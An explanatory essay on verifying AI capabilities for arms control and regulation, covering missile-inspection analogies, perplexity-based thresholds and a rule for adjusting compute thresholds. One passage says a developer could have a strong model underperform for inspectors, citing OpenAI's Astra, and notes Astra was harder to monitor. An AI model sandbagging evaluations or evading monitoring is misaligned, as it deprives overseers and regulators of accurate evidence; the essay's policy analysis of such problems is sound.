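The Soviet Union could track a Minuteman test without American permission, but a foreign government has no similar way to learn an AI model's test score. It depends on the developer to publish the score or let someone test the model.

Arms inspectors have usually had something physical to measure. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads, of which the SS-20 carried three and the SS-25 one. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) give this example in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* and argue that AI has no comparable measurement, because researchers cannot yet examine a model's internal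 workings well enough to produce conclusive evidence of what it will do.

Flight tests also gave a country a reason to be honest, because if it hid its missile's abilities by testing it badly, it would not know whether the missile worked. But an AI developer can keep one set of results for itself and show an inspector another. It could present a weaker model, or instruct a strong one to underperform, as OpenAI did with Astra. Ansari reviews twenty ways to monitor, verify and control models in use. Fifteen rely on technology that companies already sell or run, but he rates none as adequate against a highly capable state that operates the model itself.

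The problem is smaller within one country, where a regulator can demand access and punish lies, but the regulator still depends partly on what companies choose to reveal. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reported in September that OpenAI had acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders made them public. The company has since begun publishing regular reports of AI misbehaviour.

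Once a company releases a model, anyone can test it, including a rival government, so capability claims are easiest to check at that stage. However, outsiders see only the version with its safeguards on, and by then it is too late to prevent the model from being built.

### Perplexity as a shared measure

In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that all leading developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one. The proposal builds on an essay that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published eight days earlier, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The thresholds would be based on perplexity combined with other evaluations.

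Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability p to each token that actually comes next, then over N tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(sum of ln p) / N)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity.

Unlike a compute threshold, a perplexity threshold would not need yearly adjustment to account for better algorithms. This would matter more if progress accelerated. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* that Pachocki thinks AI-driven research might bring rapid breakthroughs in training as early as 2027.

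However, perplexity does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, as Pachocki acknowledges in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A limit on perplexity alone would therefore leave post-training and inference scaling free to grow. This is the same kind of gap as in SALT I, and a good reason to include the other evaluations in OpenAI's proposal.

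Comparing laboratories is also difficult, partly because their models divide text differently. Suppose one model splits a passage into 1,000 tokens and has a perplexity of 8. Another predicts the whole passage equally well but splits it into 1,250 tokens. Its perplexity is 8^(1000/1250), or about 5.3, so it wrongly appears to be the better model. Measuring the error per character instead of per token solves this, but the laboratories would still need a shared text that none of them had trained on. InfoCom notes that OpenAI calculated its published scores on its own internal code, which outsiders can't check.

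OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor their models. It found its latest release, Astra, harder to monitor than Sol. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds and what role governments would play.

### Using compute and tests together

Regulators can use both compute and capability, because compute is easier to check but capability is more closely tied to the danger. They would use a compute threshold to decide whose models need testing, and the test results to decide what those developers may do next and when the threshold has to move.

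EU and California laws already provide the first step, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the company's risk assessment to the models those laws cover. The second step exists mostly as company policy. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework remains the basis for managing the most serious risks and includes practices that go beyond the law.

The third step needs a rule for moving the threshold. One simple version starts with C, the least training compute that any model has needed to pass a test for a dangerous ability. The threshold is then:

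compute threshold = C / m

The margin m has to cover the efficiency gains that developers will make before the next review. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year and reviews are T years apart, m should be at least g^T. Suppose C is 2 × 10^25 FLOP and g is 10. With yearly reviews, m is 10, so the threshold C/m should be 2 × 10^24 FLOP. With reviews every three months, m is only about 1.8, so the threshold can be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and far fewer developers have to take the tests.

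The rule depends on someone finding the dangerous model that took the least compute to train. If m is too small, that model may fall below the threshold, where nobody is required to test it. Regulators should therefore also test a sample of smaller models, especially distilled ones. They would have to fix how much inference compute each model may use in the test, because a small model can pass some tests when given more.

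Before any model has the dangerous ability, C is unknown and developers have to forecast it. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for smaller developers, includes a way to do this. The developer first runs a test of general ability that is easy to run, and tests for specific dangers only if the model does well. The developer also uses scaling laws, which relate performance to compute, to estimate how much more training would take the model over a threshold.

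| Part of the design | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Compute threshold that triggers legal duties | In force in the EU and California |
| Legal duty to evaluate models above the threshold | In force in the EU |
| Named dangerous capabilities with required responses | In developers' own policies |
| Safety review before internal use and release | OpenAI's own practice |
| Safety case before each frontier training run continues | OpenAI's proposal, with early versions in use at the company |
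| Capability thresholds shared by all leading developers | Proposed by OpenAI |
| Thresholds for automated AI research | Proposed by the Institute for Progress |
| Test results that automatically move the compute threshold | Not in any of these laws |

The European Commission could come closest to the full design without a new law, because it can already lower its compute threshold. But it has no rule for using the results of the evaluations it requires to set a new threshold.
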